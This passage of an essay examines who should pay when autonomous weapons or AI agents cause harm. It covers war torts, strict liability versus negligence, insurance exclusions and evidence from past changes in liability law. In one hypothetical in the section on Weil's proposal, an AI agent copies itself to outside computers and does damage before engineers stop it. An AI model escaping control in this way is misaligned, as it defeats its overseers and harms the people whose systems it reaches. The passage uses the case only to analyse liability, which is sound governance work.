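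The defence may fit learning systems badly. The government can specify how thick a helicopter's hatch should be, but for a target classifier it may specify only an error rate. A court would have to decide whether an error rate is "reasonably precise". The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a supplier that tested less would have less to disclose.

A separate immunity covers combat. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the system to fire despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat. Families sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because American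 law bars claims arising from combat and the court extended that protection to the suppliers. Anyone relying on *Koohi* now would also need to consider *Hencely v. Fluor*, which the Supreme Court heard in November 2025. That case concerns a contractor in Afghanistan that allegedly broke the military's instructions.

The table applies these rules to the farm workers, assuming that they were foreigners.

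| Rule | Who would pay | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The commander's state, to the workers' state | The attack broke the laws of war |
| War torts, 2016 version | The commander's state | The attack was a serious violation; no proof of carelessness needed |
| War torts, 2022 version | The commander's state | The attack harmed civilians, lawfully or not; the standard of care is open |
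| A rule like the space convention's | The commander's state, to the workers' state | The munition caused the damage |
| Donilon and colleagues' scheme | The commander's state | A military operation harmed a civilian |
| American suit against the supplier | Probably nobody | The supplier would have to lose its immunities |
| Voluntary payment | The commander's state | It chooses to pay |

### Objections to war torts

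A duty to pay for civilian deaths would not make unlawful attacks lawful. Armies now owe nothing when they kill civilians lawfully, so having to pay could hardly make such attacks more attractive, unless payment also silenced victims or made the attacks seem respectable. Critics might still say that states would treat payment as a licence to kill civilians, and existing practice gives some grounds for this fear. To receive American condolence payments, victims of air strikes in Yemen had to give up any future claims, even though later evidence might have shown that a strike was a crime. A treaty could reduce this danger by forbidding such waivers.

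Abraham's more basic objection is that war is partly intended to hurt people, whereas owning a dog or running a reservoir is an ordinary activity that sometimes hurts them. If states had to pay for lawful collateral damage, the law would treat the same harm as both permitted and wrongful. Abraham would therefore require a breach of the laws of war before a state has to pay.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because the law can permit an act and still require payment for the harm it causes. In a 1910 Minnesota case that Abraham cites, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm. They were entitled to do so, but the ship's owner had to pay for the damage to the dock because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense. Abraham accepts that this principle could apply in war to some extent. He also accepts that there may be good policy reasons to compensate people for harm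 that is not wrongful, as long as this is not called corrective justice. His dispute with Crootof is therefore partly about which theory justifies the payments.

The need for states' consent is a more serious obstacle. Countries have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage across borders, but few have entered into force. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and four of the Security Council's five permanent members did not. States at the CCW talks in November 2026 could not even agree to "negotiate" rules on autonomous weapons.

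Crootof replies that states object to blame more than to payment. The United States offered money to the families of Flight 655 soon after the attack and settled Iran's case in 1996 for $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. She also expects public anger after a disaster to push courts towards stretching criminal law, which states would like less. Her first reply is plausible for a single notorious accident but weaker for a permanent scheme, since governments may like voluntary payments precisely because they can stop making them. Progress is more likely within countries, where legislators could change domestic rules such as *Boyle* and the combat exclusion without a treaty. Abraham argues in *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) that policy alone, not legal theory, keeps civilians from suing states in tort for wartime losses.

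Taxpayers would pay the damages, though most of them have almost no control over how an army uses its weapons. This looks unfair under the control test but is easier to defend under the benefit test, because the public shares in whatever security the army provides and can spread the cost. Donilon and colleagues count more than 400,000 civilians who died as a direct result of the wars that the United States and its allies fought after 2001. At a hypothetical $100,000 per death, compensation spread over twenty years would cost $2 billion a year, or about $6 per American. That sum is too high because other parties killed many of these people, but it also leaves out injuries and property damage.

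That defence is weaker for people under a dictatorship, who may neither choose a war nor gain from it. Still, the farm workers' families had even less control than the taxpayers.

Strict liability would make the families' case easier to prove because they would not have to show that anyone was careless. They would still have to show whose munition it was, that it killed the workers, and that the workers were civilians. In a coalition, several air forces may have been over the same district. An autonomous weapon could record its sensor data, but a loitering munition destroys itself on impact, and jamming may have stopped it from transmitting the data first.

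Courts can respond by placing the burden of proof on the party that has the information. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to pay compensation for a 2007 air strike on a housing compound in Chora, Afghanistan, that killed at least eighteen civilians. The court ruled this way because the state could not adequately show that the strike had a military target, but it stressed that its finding implied no criminal guilt. Likewise, a war torts scheme could presume that a state's weapon caused the harm if the state had been operating in the area and would not release its launch records.

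Human Rights Watch fears that compensation will displace criminal justice. Britain has paid £32 million in more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, while its courts martial have convicted six people of offences against local civilians there. Compensation may have replaced trials, or most of the harm may not have been criminal. Crootof wants both compensation and criminal punishment. She cites Henry Wirz, who ran a Confederate prison camp in the American Civil War and blamed the prisoners' deaths on shortages he could not prevent. She thinks the Confederacy should have paid for the conditions, and Wirz deserved punishment only for cruelty of his own. Convicted individuals can seldom pay compensation themselves. When the International Criminal Court ordered reparations in *Al Mahdi*, a trust fund had to cover them because the defendant had no money.

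### Adding liability to a duty of human control

Crootof proposed war torts in 2016 as an alternative to a ban on autonomous weapons, but state liability can coexist with limits on how armies use them. The laws of war protect people before an attack. People who object to letting a machine decide to kill would still object if the state paid afterwards. Liability also does not specify how large an area a commander should search or when to call off an attack.

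Strict liability would compensate victims even when a state had complied with a control rule. A state could observe every limit on area, time and type of target and still kill the three farm workers. If its liability depended on a failure of control, their families would receive nothing. Under strict liability, the families would not have to argue about whether the commander's control had been "meaningful", and a state could not reduce what it owed by buying weapons that nobody can recall. But if liability were the only rule, the state could lawfully release the munition for eight hours instead of thirty minutes, as long as it was willing to pay for any additional lorries it destroyed.

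## How each test changes the incentive to spend on safety

A state that has to pay for every lorry its munitions destroy has a financial reason to destroy fewer lorries. Likewise, the choice between the control test and the benefit test affects how many accidents AI agents cause, as well as who pays for them. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains the simple model economists use to study this effect.

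### The cost of care and the cost of accidents

Let *x* be the amount a company spends on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. Expected harm is *p(x)h*. The best level of spending minimizes the total cost, *x* + *p(x)h*, so a precaution is worth buying if it prevents more expected harm than it costs.

Suppose the logistics firm's agents have a 2% chance each year of getting into a stranger's computer and destroying records worth $10 million. The developer can build a safeguard into the model for $60,000 a year, and the firm can pay someone to review the agents' logs for $20,000 a year.

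| Precautions | Cost of care | Yearly chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Log review only | $20,000 | 1.7% | $170,000 | $190,000 |
| Safeguard only | $60,000 | 0.8% | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Both | $80,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $130,000 |

In this invented example, log review cuts the chance of harm by 0.3 percentage points with or without the safeguard. The safeguard prevents $120,000 of expected harm and log review prevents $30,000, so both are worth buying.

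Suppose first that one company could take both precautions. Under strict liability, it would pay for its precautions and for any harm. Its bill would therefore equal the total cost in the table, and it would buy both precautions to save money.

A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts set the standard of reasonable care correctly. A company that took both precautions would pay $80,000 and owe no damages. If it skipped log review, a court would find it negligent, and its expected bill would rise to $140,000 for the safeguard and $80,000 in expected damages. The model shows what each rule rewards, while studies of past changes in liability law test whether real companies respond this way.

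Under strict liability, a court has to know how much harm the company caused. Under negligence, it also has to know what precautions the company took, what others it could have taken, and what they would have cost and achieved. Courts can barely observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror or how attentively someone reads a log. Shavell (2024) counts it as an advantage of strict liability that it encourages every kind of care, including these. Negligence can also cause overspending, because a company unsure of the standard may take extra precautions in case a court makes a mistake.

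The rules differ more clearly in their effect on how much a company runs its agents than on how safely it runs them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the rules on both care and level of activity. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for accidents that care does not prevent, so it has too little reason to run its agents less.

Suppose the agents save the logistics firm $100,000 a year, and the firm pays for both precautions. Under negligence, it spends $80,000 on the precautions, keeps $20,000 and goes on running the agents. But the agents also cause $50,000 of expected harm, so overall they do $30,000 more harm than good. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that harm, so it would switch the agents off.

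This argument for strict liability is weaker if an activity also helps people who do not pay for it. If the agents brought outsiders benefits worth $40,000 a year, they would do more good than harm, but strict liability would still lead the firm to switch them off. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence partly on this ground, using for example a free model that helps some people attack computer systems but helps more people defend them. The point matters less for ordering agents, because most of their benefits go to the firm and its paying customers.

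### The cheapest cost avoider

The developer and the firm are separate companies, so the law needs a rule for which of them should pay for an accident. Guido Calabresi proposed the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. If a dog's owner could keep it in with a $50 gate lock, and the neighbor would need a $5,000 fence to keep it out, the owner should pay for any bites.

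Shavell points out that this idea assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. In the ordering example neither can, and the best result requires both precautions. If only one company could be held accountable and the other then did nothing, it should be the developer, because its safeguard alone reduces the total cost to $140,000, while log review alone reduces it only to $190,000.

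The benefit test holds the logistics firm accountable instead. The test can therefore produce less safety than the control test when the developer has the more effective precaution and the firm cannot persuade the developer to use it. With other figures, the result would reverse. If most of the danger came from careless permissions, for example, the firm would be the cheapest cost avoider as well as the company that runs the agents for its own advantage.

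Calabresi recognised that one party can sometimes pay another to take precautions. When it is unclear who can avoid an accident most cheaply, he suggested placing the cost on whoever can most easily arrange such a payment. This strengthens the case for the benefit test, since a deployer already has a contract with its developer.

### Who buys which precaution

If the developer is strictly liable, it buys the safeguard, because $60,000 of spending saves it $120,000 in expected damages. The firm owes nothing, so it doesn't review its logs. The developer could offer the firm up to $30,000 to review them, but only if it could check that someone was reading them.

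The developer will probably also raise its fees to cover the damages it expects to pay. In one version of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the provider of an AI model liable changes only the fee. In the more general version, liability can raise or lower spending on safety, because it makes safety more valuable to the companies but reduces the profits they use to pay for it.

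If the logistics firm is strictly liable and can contract with the developer, it reviews its logs and also pays for the safeguard. Any price between $60,000 and $120,000 leaves both companies better off, and the total cost falls to its minimum of $130,000. If the companies can pay any damages and write a contract that covers both precautions, safety is the same whichever company is liable.

If the firm is liable but cannot make such a contract, it only reviews its logs, and the total cost is $190,000. A contract might be impossible because the safeguard is part of a model that the firm cannot inspect, so the firm would not know whether it had got what it paid for. A small customer may also be unable to change a large developer's standard terms.

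### Choosing not to look

The control test can discourage precautions if taking them counts as having control. Suppose the developer has installed the safeguard, and the law makes the firm liable only if it controls the agents. If courts treat log review as control, a firm that reviews its logs pays $20,000 for the review and faces $50,000 in expected damages. The firm pays nothing if it skips the review, so it will prefer to skip it, although this raises the expected harm from $50,000 to $80,000.

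A court could reduce the problem by asking whether the firm could have reviewed its logs, even if it chose not to. The firm might then rent agents that keep no logs. Under the benefit test, the firm would be liable for running the agents whether or not it controlled them. Reviewing the logs would cost it $20,000 and cut its expected damages by $30,000.

Neither test fully removes a defendant's advantage from a lack of evidence, because the victim still has to show whose agent did the damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) raises the worry that developers will avoid investigating or recording dangers that could help a claimant prove negligence. Legislatures could respond by requiring investigation, by letting it count in the developer's favour, or by imposing strict liability for some risks.

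Ramakrishnan has since argued that strict liability would be at most a partial solution. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log what customers do with it. If it publishes the weights instead, a victim may never be able to prove which model an attacker used. Negligence gives the developer some reason not to publish, because a court might find publication careless, but strict liability provides no similar deterrent. This argument is persuasive for published weights but less so for a deployer's own records, because a legislature could require deployers to keep logs and direct courts to draw unfavorable inferences about those that do not.

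Higher damages can also make up for cases in which victims never trace the responsible company. Shavell's rule sets damages at the harm divided by the chance that the responsible party has to pay. If victims can trace half of all such break-ins, each company traced should pay $20 million for a $10 million loss. But as damages rise, more companies will be unable to pay them.

### A developer that cannot pay

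The developer in the example may be a start-up with only $4 million. If it is strictly liable and an accident happens, it loses all $4 million but no more. The safeguard cuts the chance of this loss by 1.2 percentage points, which is worth $48,000 to the developer. The safeguard costs $60,000, so the developer does not buy it, although it would prevent $120,000 of expected harm.

Negligence gives this developer a stronger incentive to buy the safeguard. If it skips the safeguard, it has a 2% chance of losing its $4 million, an expected loss of $80,000. If it spends $60,000 on the safeguard, a court will find that it took reasonable care, and it will owe nothing. The safeguard is worth buying under strict liability only if the developer has more than $5 million in assets, but under negligence about $3 million is enough. But the business that lost its records does worse under negligence, because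 it cannot collect even the $4 million after an accident that care did not prevent.

Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about much larger sums. He imagines a developer with $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of harm, and three possible safety programmes:

- a basic one for $10 million, which cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%;
- an advanced one for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5%; and
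- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1%.

The comprehensive programme is best for society. But under strict liability, the developer would stop at the basic programme, because the advanced one costs $40 million more and reduces its expected losses by only $25 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes. He is right about the advanced programme if it would satisfy a court, because spending an extra $40 million would then remove an expected loss of $50 million. But the comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and can remove at most the same $50 million, so on purely financial grounds the developer would not buy it under either rule. Negligence reduces the judgement-proof problem but does not solve it for the largest risks.

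### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require the start-up to insure against the full $10 million, as nuclear operators must insure up to a fixed amount. If the premium equalled the expected damages, it would be $200,000 a year without the safeguard and $80,000 with it. The start-up would buy the safeguard to get the lower premium.

It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because the safeguard and full cover would together cost $140,000 a year, while its expected loss with neither is $80,000. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

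Compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell whether a developer's safeguards work and adjusts the premium accordingly. If it charges every developer the same, an insured developer has no financial reason to take precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and that some scholars think people overstate insurers' ability to monitor their customers. The effect of insurance also depends on liability law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that an insurer has reason to prevent only the harms its customers would have to pay for.

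Shavell discusses two alternatives for companies with little money. A minimum asset requirement would keep the start-up out of the market, even if its model would do more good than harm. A tax equal to the expected harm would have the same effect on the start-up as an accurate premium, and the start-up could afford it, because $200,000 a year is much less than $10 million at once. But the government would have to estimate the chance of an accident in advance, whereas a court only has to measure the harm afterwards.

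### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers have been trying to avoid this risk rather than price it. Most general liability policies used to say nothing about AI, so they might have covered it. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, drafted optional exclusions for generative AI after insurers asked for them. The exclusions took effect in January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In July, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

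Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions had spread to errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work. Erin Kenneally says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would gain if they issued more of these policies.

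Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a divided insurance market in which many policies still do not mention AI. Some British insurers have begun to cover it explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The law firm Jones Day says in *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) that cyber or property insurance may still pay for business interruption when a logistics platform fails. That could help the logistics firm with its own losses but would not necessarily pay the stranger whose records the agent destroyed. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

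Insurers introduced these exclusions as a precaution. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm quoted in Reinsurance News, said there did not yet appear to be any claims over harmful output from language models. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous AI agents are, but they suggest that insurers lack the loss records needed to charge a careful developer less than a careless one. If a legislature made insurance compulsory now, few insurers might sell it, or they might charge everyone much the same.

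Copies of one model share flaws, which also affects the choice between strict liability and negligence. Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, finds that negligence is preferable when harms are correlated and there are many victims. Strict liability would place all the losses on one developer at once, while negligence would leave each victim of a careful developer with a small part of them. Spreading losses this way does not help a single business that loses $10 million. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different liability rules for different uses of AI, and expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability is reasonable.

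### Dividing the bill between developer and deployer

Even without insurance, a victim is more likely to be fully compensated if more than one company is liable. Under joint liability with recourse, as in the European Parliament's 2020 draft, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, which can then recover a share from the other. If the developer has only $4 million, the firm must cover the rest. This gives the firm a reason to choose a developer that can pay its share or has installed the safeguard.

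Fixed shares would weaken the incentive to take precautions. If the developer and the firm each paid half the damages, the safeguard would save the developer $60,000, exactly what it costs. Log review would save the firm $15,000 but cost $20,000. The developer needs to bear at least half the damages before it will buy the safeguard, and the firm needs to bear at least two-thirds before it will review its logs. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no fixed division would lead both to take these precautions.

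Dividing the damages by fault solves this problem. Suppose a company that skips its precaution bears the whole loss if the other took care. If the developer skips the safeguard, it faces $170,000 in expected damages, while buying it costs $60,000 plus at most $50,000 in damages. If the firm skips log review, it faces $80,000, while reviewing costs at most $70,000. Both companies then take care. Colorado uses this principle in a 2026 law on automated decisions that break state antidiscrimination law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains that the law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

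Combining the two tests is a simpler way to get much the same result. The firm is strictly liable because it runs the agents, and the developer remains liable for its own negligence because it controls the model. The firm then reviews its logs even if it has no useful contract with the developer, and the developer buys the safeguard to avoid a claim. Even the start-up with $4 million would buy it, because leaving it out would mean an expected loss of $68,000.

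The negligence part of this arrangement depends on a court finding out that the safeguard existed and what it would have cost, which the developer knows but the victim usually doesn't. Ramakrishnan proposes a partial solution for cases where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as theft. The model's behaviour would be enough evidence of carelessness to put the case before a jury, and a court might go further and require the developer to prove that it took care.

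A negligence duty should also fall on whoever is able to take precautions, so that nobody can escape it by choosing not to look for problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that present rules can expose the person who approves an agent's last step to liability while sparing the designer of the component that caused the error. In the ordering example, that would put pressure on the night supervisor, who can do little, and none on the developer.

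### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks

None of these arrangements gives companies enough incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt every company involved. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting larger.

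Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. A related talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds strict liability and a duty to carry more insurance as a model's capabilities become more dangerous.

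Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer could pay only a twentieth of the damages, so it takes only $5 million into account. Suppose also that each year there is a one in ten chance of a near miss, in which an agent copies itself to outside computers and does $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. If a court added $950 million in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer's expected liability would rise by the missing $95 million a year.

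This extends Shavell's rule about harm that victims cannot trace to its source, because a bankrupt developer also avoids paying most of what it owes. But the court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the punitive award should be $95 million, and the near miss would give the court little evidence of which figure was right. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, so Weil's approach would probably need legislation to reach careful developers.

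The proposal depends on near misses happening. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles uninsurable risks poorly if they are unlikely to produce near misses. A developer could also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil would guard against this by basing the award on how closely the two risks are correlated, but a court would have to estimate that correlation too.

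Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence, disputes one of Weil's main reasons for strict liability. Weil argues that if nobody knows how to prevent a dangerous behaviour, a court cannot say which precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. His reply seems right for a model with an obvious and serious danger, but it helps less when releasing the model was reasonable despite some remaining expected harm. Strict liability would still make the developer pay for that harm.

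### Liability as a supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a smaller role than Weil does. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation, with liability filling the gap until adequate regulation exists and supporting it afterwards. Besides the limits on what companies can pay, they point out that lawsuits can take years, that victims may not know AI was involved, and that some harms, such as election interference, are hard to turn into a claim for damages.

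They still see advantages in keeping liability once regulation exists. Courts can judge precautions that regulators have not yet considered, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies another reason to obey the rules. A company that could escape liability just by following the rules would have less reason to exceed them.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability should be central because it directly addresses the basic problem that AI companies create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Shavell's comparison supports Weil on information, because a regulator has to know what a safeguard costs and how well it works to require the right one, whereas strict liability leaves that calculation to the developer. But liability is expensive to run. Shavell cites older estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration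 for every dollar victims receive.

The ordering example shows why regulation may still be necessary. A rule requiring the safeguard would bind both the start-up with $4 million, which would skip it under strict liability, and a rich developer that underestimated the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. If a developer wrongly believed that its agents had a 0.5% chance of causing the accident, and that the safeguard would cut this to 0.2%, it would expect the safeguard to save it $30,000 under strict liability and $50,000 under negligence. Both amounts are less than the safeguard's $60,000 cost, so the developer would skip it under either test.

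## Evidence from past changes in liability law

The calculations about the developer's safeguard assume that companies compare what a precaution costs with what it saves them in damages. Economists have tested this assumption by studying what companies did after courts or legislatures changed who pays for harm. Most of the evidence comes from pollution, workplace accidents and medical devices. The case closest to the choice between control and benefit is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the US Supreme Court ruled on when a parent company must pay for pollution from a plant that its subsidiary runs.

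### When a parent company counts as an operator

The 1980 US law known as Superfund makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay to clean it up. A major clean-up costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt a subsidiary, so the government often tried to collect from the parent company. The law did not define when a parent counts as an operator, and federal appeals courts in different regions used different tests.

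| Test | When the parent paid | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the subsidiary's activities | Fourth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits |
| Actual control | The subsidiary did not act independently, for example because the parent took part in its daily operations | First, Second, Third and Eleventh Circuits |
| Piercing the corporate veil | It had misused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud | The other circuits |

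Almost any parent company can control its subsidiary, because the owner of most of a company's shares can replace the directors. In practice, the version of the control test based on this ability covered nearly every parent that the benefit test would have covered.

*Bestfoods* concerned industrial waste that Ott Chemical, a subsidiary of CPC International, had left at its plant. The trial court held CPC liable because it had chosen Ott's board and filled its senior jobs with CPC officials, and because another CPC official had helped to shape Ott's environmental policy. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach because it relied too much on the relationship between the two companies. A parent is directly liable only for its own part in managing the plant's waste or compliance with environmental rules. To hold the parent liable for the subsidiary's actions, the government has to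 pierce the corporate veil.

After *Bestfoods*, a parent could appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and take its profits without being liable for its clean-up costs. Suppose the logistics firm moved its ordering agents into a subsidiary with $500,000, and an agent did $10 million of damage by destroying a stranger's records. Under the ability-to-control test, the firm would owe the remaining $9.5 million. Under the *Bestfoods* rule, it would owe none of that unless its own staff had helped to run the agents, for example by setting their permissions. The *Bestfoods* rule would therefore give the firm a reason to keep its best engineers away from the agents.

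### What subsidiaries did after *Bestfoods*

The ruling changed the law for about half of the country's plants. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the other half for comparison. They studied plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, using pollution reports that the plants had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their main estimates compare plants in different circuits that had the same parent or released the same chemicals.

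Plants whose parent companies gained liability protection increased their ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to other plants over the next five years. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to report changing a production process to reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Such changes appeared in only about five of every 100 records, so the drop was a little under one record in 100. Output and employment did not measurably change, which suggests that pollution rose because the plants took fewer precautions, not because they produced more.

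Two other results support this explanation. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not affect, did not increase their pollution. The changes were also concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers and so were the most likely to go bankrupt and leave a parent to pay, which fits the theory of judgement-proof companies. Investors also seem to have valued the protection, because around the Supreme Court hearing the shares of parents with many affected plants rose about 1% more than those of other parents.

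The pollution result has a serious weakness. Nearly 85% of the study's records show no ground pollution. Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of each plant's releases, a common way to keep a few very large polluters from dominating the result, and added one pound to every figure because zero has no logarithm. This gives tiny changes near zero a lot of weight. Suppose one plant goes from nothing to 10 pounds while another cuts its releases from 100,000 pounds to 50,000. Total pollution almost halves, but the average logarithm rises because the first plant's change counts more than three times as much as the second's.

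In *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) reran the simplest version of the analysis on the same data using Poisson regression, which can handle zeros. The estimate changed from an increase of about 5% to a decrease of about 5%, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter. They did not rerun the more demanding versions that compare plants with the same parent company, so they did not show that the effect is absent. Such problems are common. In *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 46 papers that used similar methods. Between 14% and 37% of the main estimates gained or lost statistical significance, depending on the adjustment.

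The result on cleaner technology avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a plant reported a change. But the plants reported their own changes, the records do not show how much they spent, and the affected plants had been making more changes than the others before the ruling. The result is still fairly good evidence that parent companies allow precautions to lapse when they no longer have to pay for the damage. The evidence that total pollution rose is much weaker.

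### Lenders with influence over a borrower

Banks profit from the companies they lend to and have some influence over them, but they do not run the companies' plants. The Superfund law exempted a lender that held a site only as security and took no part in managing it. In 1990, however, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit suggested in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a bank could be liable merely for being able to affect how its borrower disposed of waste. According to the law firm Riker Danzig's *Federal Environmental Law Amended to Codify Lender Protections*, a clause in the loan agreement giving the bank influence over environmental decisions could be enough to make it liable.

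A bank could respond by using the clause to demand cleaner practices or by deleting it. The logistics firm would face a similar choice if the law treated reviewing its agents' logs as control. Congress settled the matter for banks in 1996 by protecting lenders that did not actually take part in management, even if they could have influenced it.

*Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, a 2026 working paper by the economist Aymeric Bellon, measures how the 1996 law affected borrowers. Firms whose lenders became less exposed to clean-up costs polluted more and cut their investment in pollution-reducing technology by 14.7%, while their production and employment changed little. In theory the law could have reduced pollution, because lenders facing less liability might have offered cheaper loans, leaving borrowers more money for cleaner equipment.

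Lenders could affect how a plant was run without supervising it. Bellon found that lenders with more to lose offered worse loan terms, which gave borrowers a financial reason to pollute less. An insurer that charges careless developers more would have a similar effect. Borrowers also took more care, on the whole, while their lenders were at risk, which eases the worry about deleted clauses. But these lenders held the polluted land as security, so a clean-up order threatened property they might have to take over and sell. An investor who owns shares in an AI developer can lose the investment but will not have to take over what the agent has damaged.

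The later *Apex Oil* ruling, in 2008, had the reverse effect. It made it harder for companies to escape some clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that companies that released the chemicals covered by the ruling and were close to bankruptcy saw their bond prices fall and their loans become more expensive, and that they polluted less. Creditors of a healthy company have less reason to worry about its clean-up costs, so a similar rule for AI would probably do little to discipline developers with plenty of money.

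### Hazardous work in small companies

Making wealthy companies liable can also encourage them to hand dangerous work to companies that cannot pay. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied dangers such as exposure to chemicals that cause disease years later. If a large manufacturer buys a hazardous component from a small supplier instead of making it, the supplier's workers may fall ill long after the supplier has closed. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a substantial change in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries, and suggested that companies were handing off such work on a significant scale.

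Counting new companies does not show why people founded them. The United States also created its workplace safety agency and the EPA in 1970, so some large companies may have been avoiding inspections rather than lawsuits. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by the economists Anna Alberini and David Austin, found more mixed effects when it compared states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. It found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe, though this result appeared only after the economists allowed for the possibility that a state's pollution problems had influenced its choice of law. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

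Companies have also reacted by getting bigger. According to *Growing Out of Trouble?*, firms whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if their finances were weak. These purchases might make a company better able to pay future victims, but they don't protect its workers.

Much of the damage AI agents do appears quickly, unlike the harm from slow-acting chemicals. If an agent wipes a stranger's records tonight, the small contractor that ran it will probably still exist tomorrow, although it may have very little money. Delay therefore protects companies that use agents less than it protected the manufacturers Ringleb and Wiggins studied, but giving the work to a separate company with few assets could protect them just as well. Starting a company to run software agents is also much easier than starting one to handle dangerous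 chemicals.

### Employers and fatal accidents

Workers' compensation, which does not depend on fault, is a closer test of enterprise liability. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared workplace fatality rates at different levels of compensation, using a 1982 survey of American households and then-new government figures on fatal accidents. They estimated that the rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

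Higher benefits could have made accidents more common by leading workers to take less care. Moore and Viscusi's results suggest that employers' efforts to avoid higher insurance premiums outweighed any such effect. Deaths are a better measure than reported injuries, because workers can exaggerate injuries to claim benefits.

The 20% figure is an extrapolation, because every state already had workers' compensation by 1982. The data could show how deaths varied with the size of benefits, but not what happened when a state had no scheme. States with generous benefits may also have differed in other ways, such as stronger unions. Still, the study found a sizeable effect on safety under a rule that does not require anyone to prove carelessness.

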